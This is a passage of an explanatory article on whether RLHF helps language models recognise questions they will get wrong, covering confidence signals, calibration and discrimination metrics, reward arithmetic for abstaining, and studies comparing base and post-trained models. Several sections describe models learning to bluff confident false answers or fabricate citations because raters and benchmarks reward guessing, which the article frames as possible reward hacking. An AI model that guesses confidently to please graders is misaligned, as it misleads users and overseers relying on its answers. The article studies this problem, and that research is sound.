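# Whether reinforcement learning from human feedback lets language models recognise questions they are likely to get wrong

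## What it means for a model to recognise a hard question

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, and training then makes the kind they prefer more likely. Developers use it, alongside other methods, to turn systems that predict text into assistants that answer questions. When these assistants can't answer a question correctly, they sometimes write "I don't know", hedge, or attach a low percentage to their answer, but at other times they give a false answer with no sign of doubt. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, found the research divided on whether models can tell what they do not know, and attributed part of the disagreement to differences in how studies measure confidence.

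*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" as an example of an obscure question. The answer is Idaho. An assistant that lacks this fact can signal in three ways that it is likely to get the question wrong. It can predict, before writing anything, that its answer will probably be wrong. It can write an answer, such as "Wyoming", and then give it a low chance of being right. Or it can decline to answer, which researchers call abstention.

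A model can also do none of these. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. Each reply looked certain on its own, and only the disagreement between them showed that the model was guessing.

### The signals a researcher can read

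Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used the name P(IK), the probability that "I know", for the prediction a model makes before answering. "Know" here means only that the model will answer correctly when it samples an answer in proportion to its own probabilities, so researchers can measure the true value. The team drew 30 answers to each question in a trivia set and marked them. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training data 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know". They then trained the model, with a small extra output attached, to predict the label from the question alone. For the rodeo question, a model with 52 billion parameters gave a P(IK) of 18%, which rose to 78% when the researchers placed an encyclopedia article about the Idaho hall before the question. An ordinary assistant lacks this extra output, but a user can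 ask it for a similar prediction in words.

P(IK) counts lucky answers as knowledge. For example, a model asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100 would be right about 75% of the time if it picked integers at random, a case Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans.

P(True) is the probability that a proposed answer is correct. To obtain it, researchers show the model the question and the proposed answer, ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and record the probability the model gives to "(A)". The proposed answer may be the model's own or someone else's, and the model generally has no explicit way to tell which. Kadavath and colleagues therefore treat P(True) as a question about the world and P(IK) as a question about the model, even though both concern whether an answer is right.

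Token probability needs no second question. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question the probability of the letter "B" can serve directly as the confidence in option B. For a written answer of $L$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$, Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, uses the average log-probability per token:

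$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

This figure can understate how sure a model is of a fact, because the model may split the probability among different wordings, such as "Idaho", "Idaho's" and "It was Idaho". Cacioli therefore calls the figure a measure of fluency, which depends on how predictable the phrasing is as well as on how good the answer is.

Stated confidence is what the assistant writes about how sure it is, such as "I'm 70% sure" or "probably". It is the only one of these signals that most users see. The model generates it in the same way as the answer, so training can change it without changing the token probabilities of the answers. Steyvers and Peters report that token probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. A study of one signal may therefore be weak evidence about the other.

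A model either answers a question or declines it, and how often it declines depends on the threshold set by its training as well as on what it can detect. Two models could rank their answers by reliability in the same order, yet one could decline 10% of all questions and the other 50%. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centric models, measures abstention separately from knowledge by plotting a score for factual accuracy against the share of non-correct responses in which the model declined. Used alone, that share would reward excessive caution, since a model that declined every question would score 100%. To learn whether a model declines the questions it would have got wrong, a researcher must also find out what it would have answered, for instance by running the questions again with declining forbidden.

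### How an assistant is trained

A base model has learned only to predict text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common in its training text. This example comes from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). Everything done to a model after it learns to predict text is called post-training.

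*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the recipe that most later work builds on. The OpenAI team hired 40 contractors and began with supervised instruction tuning, which used about 13,000 prompts. The contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the team trained the base model, GPT-3, on these demonstrations by next-token prediction, as in pretraining. This stage teaches the question-and-answer format, and can also teach the model to write "I don't know" if the demonstrations contain that phrase. It uses no preference data, so any change in confidence at this point is an effect of instruction tuning, not RLHF.

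Next the contractors ranked alternative responses from the model, on about 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. The usual way to fit it assumes that the difference between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer one response to the other:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

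Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen, and a response that leads by 2 points has a probability of about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The formula has no term for whether a response is true. Lambert notes that the chosen response in preference data is often not correct. It may just be clearer, safer or less wrong than the alternative.

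In the last stage the assistant generates responses to a further 31,000 or so prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left unchecked, the algorithm would find odd responses that please the reward model and nobody else. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model as it stood before this stage, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The trained model $\pi$ maximises

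$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the two models' probabilities differ and $\beta$ sets the price of the difference. The objective acts on the probabilities of whole responses, so this stage can alter token probability directly as well as the style of what the assistant writes.

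Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons and pursues the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Let $s(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ stand for the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a response $y$. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, DPO minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_c)-s(y_r)\,]\big)$$

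The loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO) falls when training raises the probability of the chosen response, relative to the starting model, by more than it raises that of the rejected one. Many studies count DPO as a form of RLHF, although it is strictly a different algorithm. Both methods train models on human preferences, or on comparisons from another AI model that imitate those preferences.

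Training on a correctness reward instead uses a program that compares the model's final answer with a known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and returns 1 for success and usually 0 for failure. Lambert calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Suppose an assistant answers the rodeo question once with "Wyoming, which opened its hall in 2013" and once with "I'm not certain, but possibly Idaho". A contractor who neither knows the answer nor looks it up may well prefer the first reply, but the program gives it 0 and the second reply 1. The program also gives "I don't know" a 0 unless its designer has arranged otherwise, which is the basis of Kalai and colleagues' argument that right-or-wrong grading favours guessing. Neither kind of training rewards an accurate report of confidence unless somebody designs it to. The term "reward model" can refer to either kind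 of reward, because some reward models learn from answers marked right or wrong rather than from preferences.

Released models have usually gone through several of these stages. Tülu 3, an open model whose recipe Lambert describes, went through instruction tuning on about a million examples, preference training on about a million pairs, and then a short run of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, finished with a stage that mixed preference and correctness rewards. Several recipes from 2026 train separate specialist models and then distil them into one. Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it therefore measures the combined effect of all post-training. To isolate the effect of human preferences, a researcher needs copies of the model saved between stages, or an experiment that changes only the reward.

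### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence figures can be good or bad in two respects. A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right: among all answers given 70% confidence, 70% are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts $N$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence and computes, in the form that *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) gives,

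$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. A score of zero is perfect, though the score depends somewhat on the choice of bins. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins, each with the same number of predictions, while other teams divide the confidence scale into equal intervals.

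Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Psychologists call it metacognitive sensitivity, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, carries the term over to AI. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). To draw the curve, the researcher slides a confidence threshold from high to low and at each point plots the share of right answers above the threshold against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

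$$\text{AUROC}=P(p_{\text{right}}>p_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(p_{\text{right}}=p_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the confidence figures matters, so halving every figure would leave the AUROC unchanged.

The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ in an answer and the outcome $c_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

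$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-c_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and a constant 50% on every answer scores 0.25.

An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Model A assigns 60% confidence to every answer, while Model B assigns 95% to its right answers and 85% to its wrong ones.

| | Confidence when right (60) | Confidence when wrong (40) | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
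|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Model B | 95% | 85% | 0.37 | 1 | 0.29 |

Model A gives every answer 60% confidence and gets 60% of them right, so its ECE is zero. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every right answer ties with every wrong one, and its Brier score is $0.6\times0.4^2+0.4\times0.6^2=0.24$. Model B's confidence is 0.05 too low on each of its 60 right answers and 0.85 too high on each of its 40 wrong ones, so its ECE is $0.6\times0.05+0.4\times0.85=0.37$. Its AUROC is 1 because every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and its Brier score is $0.6\times0.05^2+0.4\times0.85^2\approx0.29$.

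A has the better ECE and Brier score, but its confidence cannot help a user decide which answers to check, because any threshold flags either all 100 or none. With B, a threshold of 90% flags all 40 errors and no correct answers, though someone first has to find that threshold by testing the model on questions with known answers. A user who took B's figures literally would believe that each of the 40 wrong answers had an 85% chance of being right. Replacing B's 95% with 100% and its 85% with 0% would bring both its ECE and its Brier score to zero. Relabelling cannot separate A's right answers from its wrong ones, because A gives every answer the same confidence.

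Being calibrated and being able to pick out one's errors are thus separate abilities. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) notes that poor calibration leads users to misread a model's confidence figures, while zero sensitivity means the figures carry no information. Cacioli uses a similar pair of imaginary models to argue against relying on ECE. The split also occurs in practice. In the tests that *System Switch* (2026) reports, the best-calibrated models were not the ones that best separated right answers from wrong. A rise in ECE after RLHF might therefore mean that the model can no longer pick out its errors, but it might equally mean that all its confidence figures have risen and kept the same order.

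AUROC tends to vary with how good the model is at the task, so *System Switch* compares only models of similar accuracy. Post-training often changes accuracy and confidence together, and when it does, a change in AUROC can't be interpreted without the accuracy figures.

### Three explanations for a useful signal

A high AUROC shows that a model's confidence tracks correctness, but not how. Suppose that 50 of the 100 questions ask for European capitals, of which a third model gets 48 right, and 50 ask about regional halls of fame, of which it gets 12 right. It gives 96% confidence to every answer about a capital and 24% to every answer about a hall of fame. Its ECE is 0, its Brier score is 0.11 and its AUROC is a high 0.875. Within each group, however, the AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same confidence, so the model has only distinguished between two kinds of question.

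A signal that predicts whether a model will answer correctly could have three explanations. First, the model may recognise questions that are hard for anyone. The phrase "rodeo hall of fame", for example, marks a question as obscure to any reader. Kadavath and colleagues raised this doubt about their P(IK) results, and *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) argues that such cues in the question account for much of the apparent self-awareness in the literature. Second, the model may have learned its track record on similar questions, for example because training repeatedly marked down its answers on American sports trivia. Such a record need not be available only to the model itself, as *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) showed by training predictors on histories of past answers and applying them to other models. Third, the model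 may read something about its own processing of this particular question, such as whether one U.S. state's name stands out from the other candidate answers. Philosophers would call this privileged access, and *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asks whether a model judges itself better than another model can from the same visible information.

The explanations are hard to tell apart on most questions, because obscure questions are usually also ones the model has failed on before and has no clear answer to now. They make different predictions about the exceptions. For example, a model might have seen the article on Idaho's hall so many times in training that it reliably answers "Idaho". Its confidence will still be low if it follows general difficulty, or if it follows the model's record and the model usually fails on sports trivia. Only confidence based on the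 model's present state should be high here and lower for the next hall of fame on the list.

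## What human feedback should teach in theory

A language model's internal signal that it is likely to be wrong helps a user only if training connects that signal to what the model writes. In an April 2023 talk, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that reinforcement learning can do this and that training a model to imitate human answers cannot. The news site The Decoder summarised the talk, and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg restated its argument at greater length in an online essay.

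### Schulman's argument

The argument has three premises. Supervised training on human answers teaches a model to assert things it has not learned, or to withhold things it has. The model has some internal measure of its uncertainty. Reinforcement learning can teach the model to hedge or decline to answer when that uncertainty is high.

Schulman pictures the knowledge a model gains in pretraining as a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning to read answers off it. If a contractor's demonstration answers "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with "Sci-Fi", and the base model already has this fact, training teaches it to state what it knows. If another demonstration gives "Solo" as the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the base model lacks this fact, the same training teaches it to answer without knowing. Goldberg (2023) points out that the model could memorise that one pair, which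 would do little harm. The harm comes if the model generalises, as training intends, because it then learns to make things up. Contractors can also make the opposite mistake, by writing "I don't know" about something the model does know. They can't see which facts the model has, so they can't avoid either mistake.

The same conclusion follows from probability theory. Let $h$ stand for information that the contractor had when writing and the model lacks, such as a page the contractor looked up. A model that imitates the contractor as well as it can will produce answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability

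$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_h P(h\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,h)$$

Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to picking an $h$ with the probability the model assigns it, then writing as if that $h$ were known. For example, a model might give Idaho 40%, Wyoming 35% and other states 25% as the home of the rodeo hall of fame. If its contractors looked up such facts and stated them without hedging, the model will answer "Wyoming" without hedging 35% of the time. Its token probabilities may be perfectly calibrated even though none of its replies shows any doubt. Using a larger model does not solve the problem, because a model that knows more than its contractors will copy their doubts about questions it could have answered.

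Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the first premise on Llama 2 7B, a small open model, with trivia questions. They drew 12 answers to each question from the base model and counted the wrong ones to measure how unfamiliar the question was. Then they fine-tuned three copies of the model. The first trained on the correct answer to every question, and it gave more false answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second trained on the same data, except that "I don't know" replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions, and it instead declined more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third saw just as many "I don't know" labels, but on randomly chosen questions, and how often it declined did not vary with familiarity.

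These results support the first premise, but they undercut Goldberg's stronger claim that abstention requires reinforcement learning because nobody knows what the model knows. Kang's team got a usable estimate of what the model knows from twelve samples per question, then used supervised training to teach it to abstain.

The second premise is entirely empirical, and Schulman asserted it only for simple questions. The second of Kang's copies selectively declined to answer questions absent from its training, so it must have relied on some signal of unfamiliarity. That signal could have been how obscure the questions were in general, so the premise can hold in the sense Schulman needs without any privileged access.

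On the third premise, Schulman argues that demonstrations teach the model how to express uncertainty or challenge a false assumption, and reinforcement learning teaches it when to do so. Goldberg notes that the demonstrations must come first, because reinforcement learning can't reward "I don't know" if the model never writes it. Kang and colleagues tested this premise too, training models with a reward of +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The models guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining also scored −3, but abstained when it scored 0.

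That reward was for correctness, and it came from a grader that always had the answer. Whether human preferences teach the same thing is a separate empirical question, and Schulman was cautious about it. According to The Decoder, he said that RLHF relies on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right", and that labellers may lack the information to verify a statement. Long replies are harder to verify, since 100 lines of code may contain a single error.

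### When declining pays

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs $c$ points and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p-c(1-p)$ on average. This is more than zero when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c=3$ the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right, while with $c=0$ it should always answer. The same arithmetic explains the behaviour of Kang's models. A random guess among four options earns $0.25\times2-0.75\times3=-1.75$ points on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0.

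Changing the reward for declining should therefore move the threshold. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports this effect in reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. A moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

In RLHF, $c$ follows from how consistently raters prefer one response to another, rather than being set directly. Suppose raters choose a right answer over "I don't know" 90% of the time, and "I don't know" over a wrong answer 75% of the time. The gaps between the reward model's scores are then $\ln 9\approx2.2$ and $\ln 3\approx1.1$. A wrong answer therefore loses half as much reward as a right one gains, so $c=0.5$ and the threshold is one third. That threshold would reflect the raters' consistency, not the damage a wrong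 answer does. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate Schulman's complaint that a ranking-based reward gives no effective signal of how much better one answer is than another.

Raters also miss errors. Let them notice a wrong answer with probability $d$, and reward it as correct when they don't. The average reward for answering becomes

$$p+(1-p)\big[(1-d)-dc\big]=1-(1-p)\,d\,(1+c)$$

and answering pays when

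$$p>1-\frac{1}{d(1+c)}$$

For $c=3$, the threshold falls from 0.75 when raters catch every error ($d=1$) to 0.5 when they catch half, and to 0 when they catch a quarter. At that point the model maximises its reward by never declining, even though the intended penalty for errors has not changed.

Real raters do not have a single $d$, so the model is only an illustration. They probably catch most errors about familiar matters and miss most errors on hard questions, and this unevenness could do more harm than a lower threshold everywhere. Suppose raters catch 90% of errors about European capitals and 30% of errors about regional halls of fame. With $c=3$, the thresholds are 0.72 and 0.17. A language model that learned both would decline a question about a capital that it had a 60% chance of getting right, but answer one about a hall of fame at 40%. It would then abstain where raters catch mistakes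 rather than where it is most likely to be wrong. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would not help, since the extra data would contain the same bias.

### How training could distort confidence and keep its order

The threshold rule concerns what the assistant writes. For token probabilities, the penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ makes the ideal result easy to derive. For a single prompt, training maximises

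$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$. The ideal trained model's probability for each response is therefore the old probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

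Now suppose that the reward rises with the log of the reference probability, $r(y)=a\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+b$. This is not far-fetched, because the answers a good base model finds likely are more often right, and so more often the ones that people prefer. Substitution gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+a/\beta}$$

Raising probabilities to a power above one sharpens them, shifting probability from unlikely answers to likely ones. Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, has the same effect when the temperature equals one divided by that power.

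Take an exponent of 2.5 and questions with two possible answers. A 70% answer rises to $0.7^{2.5}/(0.7^{2.5}+0.3^{2.5})\approx89\%$.

| Probability of the favoured answer before training | After training |
|---|---|
| 55% | 62% |
| 70% | 89% |
| 90% | 99.6% |

If the base model was calibrated, the answers it gave a 70% probability are still right 70% of the time, but the trained model gives them 89%. The trained model is therefore no longer calibrated, but it ranks the questions by confidence in the same order, so the AUROC of the favoured answers is unchanged. Raising the temperature to 2.5 would restore the original probabilities, and Kadavath and colleagues applied this kind of correction to a model trained with RLHF. Sharpening also makes sampled answers more accurate. On the 70% questions, the calibrated base model's sampled answers are right 58% of the time ($0.7^2+0.3^2$), and the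 sharpened model's about 66%.

With more than two options, sharpening can even change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose two answers tie at 50% on one question, while on another, one answer has 45% and eleven others have 5% each. Sharpening leaves the tied answers at 50% but raises the second question's top answer from 45% to 96%.

Real rewards depart further from the assumption. If raters favour a popular misconception, it may receive a higher reward than a true answer to which the base model gave a higher probability. A reward difference of $2\beta$ multiplies the misconception's odds by $e^2\approx7.4$, enough to raise its probability from 30% to 76%. These differences vary from question to question, so no single temperature can correct them, and they can worsen discrimination as well as calibration. Training may also stop well short of the ideal distribution.

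The same formula applies to stated confidence. If the reward model scores confident phrasing ("It's Wyoming") a fixed amount higher than hedged phrasing ("It may be Wyoming"), training multiplies the odds of the confident phrasing by the same factor on every question.

### Grading that gives no credit for declining

Kalai and colleagues instead trace the problem to the tests developers use to judge their models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* first explains why base models produce falsehoods. To generate only valid statements, a model must in effect tell valid statements from invalid ones, and the team proves that the rate of generated errors is at least roughly twice the error rate on that yes-or-no task. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't tell true birthdays from false ones unless it has seen them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear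 exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% wrong, even when the text contains no errors, because the share of facts that appear once is an estimate of how many similar facts never appeared.

This result builds on a framework that Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, and *Innovation* (2026) notes a limitation of that framework. It defines a "fact" as anything that the source of the training text could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. This objection applies less to the 2025 proof because it starts by separating valid statements from errors.

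An assistant need not repeat these base-model errors, because it can decline to answer. Kalai's team argues that developers give it little reason to do so. Of ten prominent benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", which is the case $c=0$. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies on a scale, and its rubric may place "I don't know" below a fair reply that contains falsehoods. Four of the ten use language models as graders, which may occasionally mark a bluff as correct, just as a rater can miss an error.

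*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version in *Nature*, adds an experiment with 4,326 short factual questions. A model answered each question twice and declined to answer if it judged the two answers inconsistent. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced accuracy from 71% to 61%. The reported scores with a one-point penalty for errors imply that wrong answers also fell, from about 28% to about 9%. A developer who compared the two systems on accuracy alone would therefore choose the one that makes about three times as many errors.

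Their remedy is to state the penalty in the question, for example that mistakes cost 3 points and "I don't know" scores 0. All four models they tested, leading systems of late 2025, declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough to avoid scoring below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. A score below zero means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

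One weakness of the argument is that the reward model in RLHF predicts raters' preferences rather than benchmark accuracy, and raters may like an honest expression of uncertainty. The paper asserts that leaderboards affect the result through developers' choices of data, methods and models, but it does not measure this influence. It also cites evidence that RLHF and direct preference optimisation reduce some falsehoods, including common misconceptions, so the incentive to guess can't be the only influence on models during post-training.

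In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate incentive from inability as causes of fabricated citations. Naboulsi put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open models, saved at different stages of training. Some questions called for well-known sources, some for obscure but real ones, and some had no correct citation. Post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models but not in base models. Before collecting data, Naboulsi had also predicted that this increase would be greatest where fabrication was most tempting, but it was not. The first analysis had only a 73% chance of detecting the expected effect, but a second, with 15 versions and an 83% chance, did not detect it either. Post-trained models may just be better at following an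 instruction to supply citations. Naboulsi concludes that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could show that the reward causes fabrication.

The mathematician Wei Xing accepts OpenAI's explanation of hallucinations but doubts its proposed solution. In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Xing argues that confidence thresholds would make chatbots worse to use and that assessing uncertainty takes more computing than guessing. If Xing is right that users prefer confident replies, better benchmarks may not be enough, because the raters in RLHF could share that preference. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question.

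The case against right-or-wrong grading also assumes that the test-taker knows the probability $p$ and covers only how they should act on it, so it leaves open whether a model can estimate $p$ at all.

### What each argument predicts

| Argument | Prediction | Evidence against it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation teaches assertion | Unhedged errors appear after instruction tuning, before any preference training | Selective declining after training on demonstrations that ignore what the model knows |
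| Accurate rewards teach declining | Abstention rises as $p$ falls, and a larger penalty for errors increases it | Abstention that ignores $p$ even when the grader is always right |
| Raters miss errors | Models decline too rarely on topics that raters can't check | No change when raters receive the correct answers |
| RLHF sharpens probabilities | ECE worsens, AUROC barely moves, and one temperature repairs calibration on every topic | A large fall in AUROC, or a different temperature for each topic |
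| Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing | Models chosen for accuracy rarely decline until a prompt states a penalty | Frequent declining in models selected on accuracy alone |

Several of these predictions could hold for the same model, because they concern different signals. RLHF might sharpen the token probabilities and preserve their order, while errors that raters miss teach the model to leave uncertainty out of its text. A researcher would then find a good AUROC for the probabilities and a poor one for stated confidence. Missed errors and right-or-wrong grading both teach the model to decline too few questions. Giving raters an answer key should correct only the missed errors, because under right-or-wrong grading "I don't know" still earns the same as a wrong answer.

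## Calibration measured before and after human-feedback training

If RLHF only sharpens a model's probabilities, it should make the model overconfident, and adjusting a single temperature should correct the overconfidence. Kadavath and colleagues reported early evidence of this in 2022, from a "quick experiment" in a study of base models.

### The first comparisons

The researchers' base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The largest was well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Calibration depended a good deal on the format. It improved when the prompt included a few worked examples and got worse when the last option was replaced with "none of the above".

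The team then tested assistants that Anthropic had trained from these base models with RLHF. The assistants looked very poorly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations. Using the same temperature for all three makes the result more convincing, since a separate temperature for each could hide differences between them. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could fix.

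These results are calibration curves, without an AUROC. A well-calibrated curve is still some evidence of discrimination if the confidence levels vary. Suppose a model gives half its answers 90% confidence and the other half 50%, and both figures are accurate. Its AUROC is then 0.74, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The repaired curves therefore suggest that RLHF left the models with some ability to rank answers by how likely they are to be correct. They don't show how much of that ability RLHF removed, and because Kadavath's charts count every option, part of the spread in confidence may come from options that the model easily rejected. The experiment also compared base models with finished assistants, so it did not separate the effect of RLHF from that of any earlier tuning.

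OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots a similar pair of curves for part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They compare the probability the model gave each of the four options with how often that option was correct. The ECE was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 for the post-trained model. This tenfold rise became the standard evidence that RLHF harms calibration, although the comparison covers all of GPT-4's post-training, not just RLHF, and includes no AUROC to show whether the model's confidence became better or worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

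### Asking the assistant for a percentage

Most users of the commercial assistants of 2023 could not see token probabilities, so Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested whether the assistants could state a useful confidence instead. They used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from the science exam set SciQ and all 817 from TruthfulQA. They sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common answer as an estimate of its probability. They compared this estimate with the percentage confidence that the assistant stated with a single answer.

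On TriviaQA, the stated percentage was better calibrated for all five assistants:

| Assistant | ECE, sampled share | ECE, stated | Selective accuracy, sampled share | Selective accuracy, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.869 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.839 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.882 | 0.903 |
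| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.865 | 0.793 |

Selective accuracy is the accuracy an assistant would have if it answered only the questions on which it was most confident, averaged over all possible cut-offs. Tian's team call it AUC, but unlike AUROC it rises with overall accuracy as well as with better ranking of answers by confidence. On this measure, the stated percentage did better than the sampled share for two assistants and worse for three. Some of the sampled share's advantage may come from accuracy, since the most common of ten answers is often better than a single attempt.

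On TruthfulQA, four of the five assistants had higher selective accuracy with stated confidence than with confidence measured by the share of sampled answers that agreed. GPT-4 scored 0.622 with stated confidence and 0.462 with the sampled share. This is likely because an assistant can repeat the same misconception in all ten samples, which makes the share high even though the answer is wrong.

Asking for several guesses improved calibration further. When ChatGPT gave four guesses to each SciQ question, with a probability for each, its ECE fell from 0.234 to 0.065. Its selective accuracy rose only from 0.744 to 0.763, so most of the gain came from probabilities that better matched how often it was right, rather than from better ranking of the questions by how likely it was to answer them correctly.

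Fitting a temperature improved the calibration of the sampled shares less than it had for Kadavath's assistants. For GPT-4 on SciQ, it reduced the ECE of the sampled shares from 0.219 to 0.165 and that of the stated percentages from 0.201 to 0.084. Taking only ten samples may partly explain the smaller improvement, because when all ten agree, the estimated probability is 100%, which changing the temperature doesn't alter.

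These results compare two signals in models that had already gone through RLHF. To compare models before and after post-training, Tian's team used Llama 2 70B, whose developer had released both the base model and the chat version. The chat version's token probabilities generally had a higher ECE and lower selective accuracy than the base model's. This is some evidence that post-training damaged discrimination too, but selective accuracy also falls when a model simply gets more questions wrong. The chat version had received supervised tuning as well as RLHF, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

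### Why a base model should be calibrated at all

Base models are often calibrated, even though nobody trains them to know how often they are right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) suggest why in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, and why preference training might undo this calibration.

The team, at Apple, study what they call semantic calibration. They put each question to a model 50 times and group the replies by meaning, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer. For a question $x$, let $B_x(z)$ be the answer that a reply $z$ expresses. The probability of answer $k$ is the total probability of all the replies that express it:

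$$\pi_x(k)=\sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k}p(z\mid x)$$

The researchers estimate these totals from the 50 replies, and the largest is the model's semantic confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often the answer with the largest total is correct.

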